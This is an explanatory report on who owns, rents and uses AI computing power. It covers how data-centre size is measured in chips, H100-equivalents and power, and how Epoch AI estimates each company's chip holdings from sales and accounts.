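# Who Holds AI Computing Power: How Holdings Are Measured and Reported, and Whether Their Concentration Matters

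## AI computing power and who owns, rents and uses it

AI computing power, usually called compute, is the capacity of specialised chips to perform the calculations that artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on. A handful of companies own most of these chips, while many companies that build AI models own hardly any. For example, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent nearly all the hardware they use.

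Companies publish little about their holdings, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates, many of them from one research nonprofit, Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Analysts convert other chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing their rated speeds with that of the H100, a widely used AI chip. The total has grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of findings, puts third-quarter 2026 shipments of one chip family, Google's TPU, at 2 million H100e. The amount of compute sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

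### What AI chips do

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that change as the model learns from data. Building and running the model both require an enormous number of multiplications and additions, many of which can happen at the same time. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed for this parallel arithmetic. The main examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named for the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022. A typical AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

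Training is the process of building a model. The largest training run in Our World in Data's estimates is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 940 septillion calculations (940 followed by 24 zeros). An H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. At that rate, one H100 would need about 15,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra, and 100,000 of them would need eight weeks. Real chips fall short of their rated peak, so the training would take more chips or more time than this. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the US think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that using more chips accounts for 40% of the growth in training compute, while longer runs and better chips account for the rest.

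AI developers use their chips for experiments as well as final training runs. These experiments help researchers find out what to train and how, and in 2024 they took up most of OpenAI's research and development compute.

Inference means running a finished model for its users. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that each question to a model consumes compute. One answer needs very little compared with a training run, but OpenAI has around a billion users. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Many chips can do either job, so a developer that controls its capacity can move some of it between serving customers and research.

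A cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one task. Chips that share a training run need fast connections because they continually exchange results. A data centre houses such chips, along with their power supply and cooling. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) that run specialised AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings need not have a network between them, so one data centre may contain several clusters. One of the largest is Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts, roughly the demand of a city the size of San Diego.

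### One chip from designer to user

Several companies can plausibly claim to "have" the computing power of the same chip, each in a different sense. An Nvidia chip used for OpenAI's work is one example.

Nvidia designs it. By late 2025 Nvidia's designs supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, which is the figure behind many statements that Nvidia dominates AI compute. It describes what Nvidia has sold. Once a sale is complete the chip belongs to a customer, and Nvidia has no routine say over what runs on it. (The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million physical chips by that time. The match with the 20 million H100e above is a coincidence: some chips are much faster than an H100 and others slower, and the average happened to come out close to one.)

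Nvidia has no factory for making the chip, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive component that TSMC combines with the rest of the chip. These manufacturers hold chips only until they deliver them, but they largely determine how much new compute can be produced in a given year. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

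Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. That customer may be a server assembler, a firm that builds chips into complete computers but doesn't train models itself, so a chip can count as sold before anyone can use it. Installation adds a further delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get from delivery to paid use, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. If chips started work one quarter after their sale, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If the delay was two quarters, about 12 million were running.

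The finished servers go to an owner, often a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are the largest data centre companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, though some writers leave Oracle out. All except Meta run large cloud businesses, renting out computers in their data centres to other firms. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The chip in this example might belong to Oracle, which owns the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Oracle "has" the compute in the ordinary sense of property, because it paid for the hardware and chooses whom to rent it to, within the contracts it has signed.

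OpenAI rents chips, mostly on long-term contracts, so for several years it can treat them much as if it had bought them. A chip can also be rented twice, since Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers.

Usually the renter is also the user, meaning the company whose work the chip performs. People who type questions into ChatGPT have no control over the hardware, and analysts of compute do not count them as its users. The user is harder to identify when a cloud company offers a developer's model to its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's chips. OpenAI does not pay for that capacity and may be unable to switch it to research, so it is debatable whether OpenAI "has" it. Anthropic has similar arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it pays for the chips' time and books all the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI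 Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows the companies' own accounting, so it includes this compute in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's. The choice could change either estimate by 10–25%.

Google's TPU passes through fewer companies. Google designs the chip with help from the semiconductor company Broadcom, TSMC makes it, and until recently nearly every TPU went into Google's own data centres. Google therefore both designed and owned the chips, and it used some of them itself. AI developers have begun to take on these roles too. Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of TPUs in 2026, and Broadcom has started to ship a chip of OpenAI's own design, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September 2026.

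### Deals that split ownership

It can be hard to say who owns computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPU systems without buying them. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, which buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which gains from the sale of TPUs, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it must then cover most of any remaining loss on that part of the debt.

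The buildings have a separate set of owners. At five sites, project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres. They lease the space to Fluidstack, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent.

So a company with no AI business of its own holds title to the chips, other companies own the buildings that house them, and Anthropic decides what the chips compute for as long as it pays. If it defaults, control could pass to Broadcom. An analyst who wants to list a single owner has to pick a convention. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, based on who controls the compute, and credits compute rented from a cloud company to the cloud company. Yet it also credits xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX has since acquired, with some data centres in which outside investors have a share. Anthropic's leased TPUs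 resemble both cases, so they might count as Anthropic's if treated like xAI's data centres, but not if treated like rented cloud compute.

An owner holds the chips as property and controls who may use them. A renter pays to run work on another company's chips for a set period. A user is the company whose work runs on the chips. One company can be all three at once for different chips. Meta owns a very large stock of chips and also rents from Google and CoreWeave. xAI built its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own models, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

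### Why owning and using give different rankings

The difference matters most for frontier developers, the companies or divisions that build the most capable AI models. *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five that Epoch AI believes have the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Developers with much less hardware, including leading Chinese laboratories, also count as frontier developers if their models are competitive.

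Google owns the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its stock at around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic, and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with internal uses such as the recommender systems that choose which advertisements and videos people see.

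Cloud suppliers own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a ranking by ownership would place both near zero. A ranking by use would place OpenAI much higher. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.6 million for DeepMind, with error ranges so wide that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, even though the company owns few chips.

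Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts the owners or the users of compute. By Epoch AI's count, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the compute running at the time. Citing the ownership figure to show that a few AI laboratories control most of the world's compute therefore confuses hyperscalers with frontier developers, two groups that overlap only in part.

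Measuring how much computing power each firm holds requires a common unit for very different chips and a decision about whether "hold" means own, rent or use. The data is also hard for outsiders to get. Chip designers report revenue but seldom say how many chips each customer received. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its capacity over several years, and it gave the figures in gigawatts of electric power, not in chips. Analysts have to estimate the rest from accounts, press reports and pictures of buildings.

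If a few firms hold most of the compute, AI developers may depend on their competitors for it. Google and Amazon, for example, supply Anthropic with chips while developing their own AI models. Concentration might make it easier for governments to oversee AI, because they would have fewer companies to deal with, but those companies might also have the money and influence to resist oversight.

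## Comparing clusters by chip count, performance and electric power

Companies and analysts state the size of an AI data centre in chips, H100-equivalents (H100e), megawatts or dollars, and the order of the largest sites can change with the unit. In late November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer data centre in Memphis, first by electric power (1,246 megawatts) and by performance (about 1.48 million H100e). Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was second by power, with 1,037 megawatts against 824 for Stargate Abilene, the Oracle site that OpenAI uses. Abilene was second by performance, with 1.02 million H100e against New Carlisle's 818,000, because its Nvidia chips do more calculations per watt than Amazon's.

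### Counting chips

A chip count is useful for questions about supply, such as what share of a factory's output one buyer has taken. It works as a measure of computing power only when the chips are all the same model. The H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, compared with 1,299 trillion for Amazon's Trainium2 and about 5,000 trillion for Nvidia's B200, which belongs to the newer Blackwell generation. The B200's rated peak is nearly four times the Trainium2's.

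Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia sells B200 GPUs in pairs as part of a "superchip" called the GB200. Its standard server rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. A company that announces 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, industry sources that mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200 GPUs.

Electric power helps to settle such cases. In a stock market filing, SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, described the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 "GB200 processors" with about 210 megawatts of "compute power". Globaia (2026), a republished copy of a dataset on AI data centres, quotes the passage. That is about 1,900 watts per processor. A GB200 server draws about 1,830 watts for each GPU, and a superchip with two GPUs would need about twice that, so a "processor" in the filing is almost certainly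 one GPU.

### Converting chips into performance

The formula for H100-equivalents uses rated speeds in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second:

H100e = number of chips × dense 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the speed of one H100, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 H100e, a B200 as 2.53 and Google's TPU v7 as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* applies the method to a site with a mixture of chips. SpaceXAI had installed 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s there by July 2025. The H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, so the H100s and H200s together count as 200,000 H100e. The B200s are 13% of the chips but add about 76,000 H100e, which is 27% of the site's total of 276,000.

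The formula specifies dense speeds to avoid the common error of mixing dense and sparse speeds. Nvidia usually quotes its chips' speeds "with sparsity", which counts multiplications the chip can skip if a developer sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern. This doubles the number on the data sheet. The H100's listed speed is 3,958 trillion operations per second, but its dense speed is 1,979 trillion. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity, so the dense speed is the relevant one. An analyst who uses sparse speeds for both the chip and the H100 still gets the right ratio, since the doubling cancels out. But dividing the Trainium2's dense speed by the H100's sparse speed, for example, would halve the estimate of New Carlisle's performance.

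The formula also requires the types of chips at a site, which owners often keep private. When they do, Epoch AI assumes that a new building holds whatever its owner was buying about a quarter earlier. A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than a wrong measurement of the building. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips were inside a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The estimated number of chips rose from about 101,000 to 173,000, but estimated performance fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because the revised mixture included many slower chips. The power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 megawatts.

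### Chip power, IT power and facility power

Electric power is the measure most closely tied to a site's physical construction. Utilities have to supply it, it often appears in permits, and analysts can estimate it from the cooling equipment around a building. But power figures are easy to misread, because a chip, its server and the whole facility each have a different one.

IT power is the peak power that all the computing equipment can draw, without cooling and other building loads. When the number of chips is known, Epoch AI calculates it and the facility's total power as follows:

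IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per chip includes a share of the power used by the server's other parts, such as memory and ordinary processors. The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power divided by its IT power. Operators usually report an average over some period, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. It tends to be somewhat higher than the average because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has evidence about the particular site.

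Power figures for the first cluster at Colossus 2 differ by a factor of about two and a half, depending on what is counted. Its 110,000 GPUs alone draw about 130 megawatts. The 210 megawatts in SpaceX's filing appear to be server power. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 239 megawatts of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 would bring the whole facility to about 335 megawatts.

All of these power figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Announcements also tend to give the power a campus will need when finished. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the New Carlisle campus would ultimately draw 2.2 gigawatts, but its working buildings had an estimated IT power of 0.63 gigawatts at the end of that year.

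Even a correct IT power figure gives only a rough idea of performance, because newer chips do more with each watt. Based on Epoch AI's model of chip use, one megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100s, or about 480 B200s, which match the performance of 1,210 H100s. A megawatt of Trainium2s provides 754 H100 equivalents (H100e). The range is wider across other designers' chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 480 H100e per megawatt at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, and about 1,400 at Lake Mariner, where Anthropic uses TPU v7s. Converting the gigawatts OpenAI discloses into performance therefore requires an assumption about which chips the power supplies.

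### New Carlisle and Abilene compared

Amazon's Indiana site and Oracle's Texas site make a good test of these measures because they reached almost the same performance with very different hardware. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the Indiana site had 11 working buildings and 471,000 H100e in late December 2025. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the Texas site had four working buildings and 509,000 H100e in late May 2026.

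New Carlisle's total of about 471,000 corresponds to about 718,000 Trainium2 chips (718,000 × 1,299 ÷ 1,979). Each Abilene building holds an estimated 50,400 Blackwell GPUs, so four buildings hold 201,600. Half are B200s and half are B300s, a later version that Epoch AI credits with the same 8-bit speed. Abilene's total is therefore about 509,000 (201,600 × 5,000 ÷ 1,979).

| | New Carlisle, December 2025 | Abilene, May 2026 | New Carlisle ÷ Abilene |
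|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 718,000 | 202,000 | 3.6 |
| Performance (H100e) | 471,000 | 509,000 | 0.93 |
| IT power (megawatts) | 626 | 412 | 1.5 |
| H100e per megawatt | 753 | 1,236 | 0.6 |
| Estimated capital cost | $23.7 billion | $15.6 billion | 1.5 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site had about three and a half times as many chips as Abilene and used about 50% more power, but had slightly less performance. Comparing only the chip counts would make New Carlisle seem far larger.

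The ranking also depends on the dates compared. In December 2025 Abilene had only two working buildings and 255,000 H100e, little more than half of New Carlisle's total. Both clusters had grown by May 2026, but New Carlisle, with 686,000 H100e, was still ahead on performance. Abilene overtook it only when its last four buildings came into use, between September and November 2026.

Company statements give some support to the sites' power figures. Applying the IT power formula to Abilene's chips gives about 434 megawatts. Epoch AI uses 412 instead, because Crusoe, the site's developer, reported 103 megawatts per building. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six buildings had 618 megawatts, also 103 per building. For New Carlisle, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2s were running in Indiana, which fits the estimate of roughly 460,000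 for the seven buildings then complete.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that, for sites in general, about one in five IT power estimates is probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. The 8% performance gap between the two sites is much smaller than that, so it is not reliable evidence of which was ahead. The gap in chip count is too large for an error of this size to reverse. Trackers can also disagree about rankings. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* noted that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first campus to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

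Comparing one site's IT power with the other's facility power is also misleading. Epoch AI compared six sources that ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts and settled on 147 megawatts of facility power for each building in Abilene, or 588 megawatts for four buildings. That is close to New Carlisle's 626 megawatts of IT power, so the sites look almost equal. With the usual hyperscaler PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle's facility power would be about 750 megawatts.

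### Why dollars add little

Epoch AI calculates the costs in the table from IT power, so they are not evidence of what companies spent. It multiplies each site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utilities. The cost ratio between two sites is therefore always the same as their power ratio. The model uses one price per watt for all hardware, although Amazon's own chips are probably cheaper than Nvidia's, so the true cost of New Carlisle may be lower than the estimate.

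Published budgets don't all cover the same things. DataCenterNews called New Carlisle an $11 billion campus, less than half of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the part running at the end of 2025. The lower figure may leave out most of the computing hardware. Dollar figures for two sites are comparable only if both include the chips and refer to the same stage of construction.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

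H100e measures how fast chips could calculate without interruption. In practice, a chip spends part of its time waiting for parameters and data from memory and, in a large cluster, for results from thousands of other chips. Software affects how well these transfers overlap with calculation, and a single failed chip can interrupt a training run that depends on all of them.

H100e doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, which helps when a model is too large for one chip or when the chip answers users one word at a time. It still counts as one H100e because the two chips have the same rated 8-bit speed. Similarly, a thousand chips in separate offices would have the same H100e as a thousand chips in one tightly connected cluster, though they would be nearly useless for training a large model together.

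A chip's H100e rating also depends on the number format used to measure its speed. Computers can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and most AI chips run faster with fewer bits because each calculation is simpler. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes that most frontier training uses that format. It says inference is more likely to use 4 bits, so a chip that is especially fast at 4 bits may be worth more to a company serving users than its H100e rating suggests. For older chips without 8-bit support, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. This is a reasonable way to count what those chips can do, but it means that H100e ratings are not all based on the same format.

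Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 H100s that could train GPT-6 Astra in eight weeks at full rated speed would need about 20 weeks. Small differences in utilisation could also reverse the order of New Carlisle and Abilene. If Abilene's chips ran at 35% of their peak, New Carlisle's would do the same amount of work at 38%. Amazon and Nvidia chips run different software, so a gap of this size is quite possible in either direction.

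Average power consumption does not measure utilisation. Chips draw power while they wait for data, so a site that uses 70% of its electrical capacity may be performing a much smaller share of the calculations its chips are rated for. Measuring achieved performance requires knowing how many calculations a job involves, how many chips ran it and how long it took. H100e is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a site can do, and it is a fair basis for comparison mainly when sites have similar chips and do similar work.

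### One building, one campus or several linked sites

All of these measures also depend on where a site begins and ends. Epoch AI's rule of thumb groups buildings less than 10 km apart, which can join quite separate structures. According to the entries in Globaia, Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, with 770,000 H100e, includes conventional buildings, large tents, and halls owned by the data centre companies QTS and Vantage.

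Companies sometimes draw the boundary of a cluster much more widely. Project Rainier is Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic, and its largest known site is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Claude was running on one million Trainium2 chips across three states. In the same month, the head of Amazon's cloud business put the number in Indiana at about 500,000. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who took "Project Rainier" to mean the Indiana campus would place all one million chips there, about twice Amazon's figure.

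Microsoft has gone further and connected distant sites with a dedicated network. Its Fairwater data centres in Georgia and Wisconsin had about 769,000 and 446,000 H100e. Together they had 1.2 million, more than Abilene, but neither would make the top three on its own. They should count as one cluster only if their chips work on the same task. Epoch AI notes that developers have trained models across several campuses, but that this is still uncommon and has only been done at a smaller scale than the leading models need.

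An owner can divide the chips at a single campus among customers or run many jobs on them at once. Colossus 2 is the largest known site by power and performance, but SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. Its 1.48 million H100e are therefore a good measure of what SpaceXAI has built in one place, but not of how much compute SpaceXAI has for its own models or how large a training run anyone has carried out there.

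### How fast the largest site is growing

The performance record for a single site has grown faster than the power record. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the performance record had doubled about every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year. In September, Axel Campos and Cottier, also for Epoch AI, found that the record for IT power had doubled about every ten months, growing 2.3-fold a year.

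Performance at the largest sites has grown faster than power because chips have become more efficient. In August 2024 Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the records for both, with 237 megawatts and about 80,000 H100e. The following month Colossus 1 passed it in performance, reaching 100,000 H100e with only 139 megawatts. If the trends in both are right, compute per megawatt at the record-holding sites has grown by roughly 40% a year. Anyone tracking only power would have underestimated how quickly the largest sites' performance was growing.

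Neither growth rate is precise. The performance trend rests on ten record-setting points. When Cottier repeatedly varied the data within their likely errors, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The power trend rests on six points, two of which are New Carlisle exceeding its own previous record. The 90% interval for its doubling time runs from 8 to 13 months. The performance trend has held up well so far. Extended to the end of November 2026, it gives about 1.45 million H100e, very close to the estimate for Colossus 2.

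Growth over a longer period looks a little slower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, a summary of the same research, reports that their hardware costs and power needs had doubled every year. Growth may have sped up since then, but the error ranges of the newer estimates include the older rates.

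Campos and Cottier expect three sites under construction to set power records in 2028, but these sites have only about half the power that the trend predicts for their completion dates. They regard this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because construction schedules and power estimates are uncertain. Cottier expected no site to exceed Colossus 2's performance by much until the second half of 2027, and expected performance growth to return to its earlier trend around the end of that year, as the next very large campuses open.

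## Estimating who owns the chips from sales and company accounts

Sales figures cover most of the world's AI compute, so Epoch AI uses them to estimate how many chips each company owns. Nvidia, Broadcom and other listed chip sellers publish their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate how many chips each seller has delivered, then divides the chips among the buyers. Outsiders have measured too few data centres to work out a company's holdings by adding them up. In early 2026 the sites in Epoch AI's survey of large data centres held less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

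### From revenue to chips sold

The basic calculation is simple:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price of that model

Nvidia splits its reported data centre revenue into compute and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, data centre revenue was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from compute. Epoch AI assumes 1–5% of compute revenue is software and cloud services, and uses remarks by Nvidia's executives to divide the rest among chip models.

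Nvidia doesn't publish its chip prices, so estimates of them come from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI's ranges for the H100 and H200 run from $22,000 to $35,000, depending on the year, and its range for a B200 in the usual server is $33,000 to $42,000. Prices are hard to estimate partly because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, which bring in more revenue per chip.

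The H100 and H200 together make up Nvidia's Hopper generation. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper sales outside China. That is 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Huang's count is close to Epoch AI's, but his revenue figure is about $26 billion lower. Rounding may explain the gap, or some of the $126 billion may have come from server parts and cheaper chips.

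Huang's figures can also be used to test the whole model. Through October 2025, the model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with Huang's totals of 4 million and 3 million. The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took Huang's figures into account when it chose its price ranges. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data describes a programming error that had made prices too high. Correcting it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The Blackwell count, which is 15% below Huang's, is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

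Google does not sell its TPUs to itself at a published price, but it buys them from Broadcom, whose accounts give a way in. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of it to Google. To get a price, it estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

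price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. The method gives a median price of $12,000 for the TPU v7. One research firm put the price at $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50% more chips.

Estimates of computing power also depend on the split between chip generations. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had thought. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, and their estimated computing power by 36%.

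Amazon's Trainium chips have no comparable seller, because Amazon does most of the design work itself. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2s at 2.5 million by working backwards from Amazon's data centres for Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon said that it had "landed" just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure in place of its own estimate, which was about 1.8 times as high.

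### Dividing Nvidia's sales among buyers

Through 2025, Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because they go to many buyers, often through server makers. Nvidia said that cloud service providers brought in about 45% of its data centre revenue in the quarter ending July 2024, and that large cloud service providers brought in about 50% in most of the following year. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and assumes that Nvidia's figures include chips they bought through server makers.

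Nvidia put the share of its top five customers, including Meta, at "slightly over 50%" for the quarter ending January 2026. This was about the same percentage as before, but it now covered an additional company that buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's output. The hyperscalers' share had therefore fallen, as Nvidia also said.

None of these statements gives a figure for a single company, so Epoch AI uses estimates from financial and industry analysts. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. The research firm Omdia instead estimated how many chips companies bought, putting Microsoft at 485,000 in 2024 and Meta at 224,000. Epoch AI averages such estimates and divides by 0.88, because data centres made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year.

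| Company | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | Capex, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | about $110 billion |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | $72 billion |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | highest of the five |
| Google | 8% | 9% | about $90 billion |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | about $35 billion (year to November) |

Epoch AI had few fresh analyst estimates for the 2025 column, so it adjusted the older shares until they agreed with Nvidia's statements and with each company's capex (capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings). For instance, if Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capex in 2025, even though AI was pushing that capex up. A share of about 13% avoids this mismatch.

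Capex is a much less precise guide for the other companies. Amazon spends the most, but a large minority of the money goes into warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google's total includes data centres full of TPUs. Oracle leases its buildings, so nearly all its capex is equipment, and Epoch AI therefore puts Oracle's share of Nvidia's sales above the 6% suggested by capex alone. Oracle's largest site, Abilene, provides some support for this. A share of 7–8% would mean Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025, and Abilene had about half that amount by September.

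Buyers almost never disclose their purchases. Meta came close in January 2024, when it said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. That would have been about 12.5% of the 2.7 million Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold, slightly above the analysts' figure for Meta. But Meta never confirmed that it bought that many. There is even less evidence for Amazon and Google. Epoch AI considers shares as low as 5% or as high as 15% unlikely for either company in 2025, so the 9% estimate is quite uncertain.

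AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, discloses even less about its customers. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of all units of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI treats these as high-end estimates, and for 2025 it uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share.

### Correcting for cheaper prices

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue is slightly lower than its share of the chips if it pays less for each one. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do. Let *h* be the hyperscalers' share of chips sold, *d* their discount and *p* the full price that everyone else pays. Then:

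average price = p × (1 − h×d)

hyperscaler price = p × (1 − d)

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers buy half the chips at a 5% discount, the average price is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, times what they pay. At a 10% discount, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI therefore raises hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6%. This moves Microsoft from 21% of the revenue to about 22% of the chips, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the 21% figure.

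### Nvidia's newer split

In November 2026 Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for one quarter. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, lists $60.1 billion of this, or 56%, as "Hyperscale". Revenue from AI clouds, industry and other businesses made up the other $47.5 billion and had grown by 195% in a year.

Nvidia has probably changed which customers it counts as hyperscale, so the 56% shouldn't go into one trend line with the "slightly over 50%" of January. According to the filing, data centre revenue grew by 110% overall and by 195% outside hyperscale, which implies that hyperscale was about 69% of the total a year earlier. Without a change in definition, the share would have had to fall from 69% to just over 50% in the next quarter, which is hard to believe.

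### How the 90% intervals work

Every step so far involves a guess, and Epoch AI combines the guesses with a Monte Carlo simulation. For each uncertain input, such as a chip's price or a buyer's share, a computer picks a random value from the range the analysts consider plausible. It then calculates how many chips each company would own, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the top of a typical interval is about twice the bottom.

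An interval can only account for the errors its makers thought of. Without Amazon's disclosure, the Trainium2 model gives an estimate of 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3–2.7 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is just inside the lower end of that interval.

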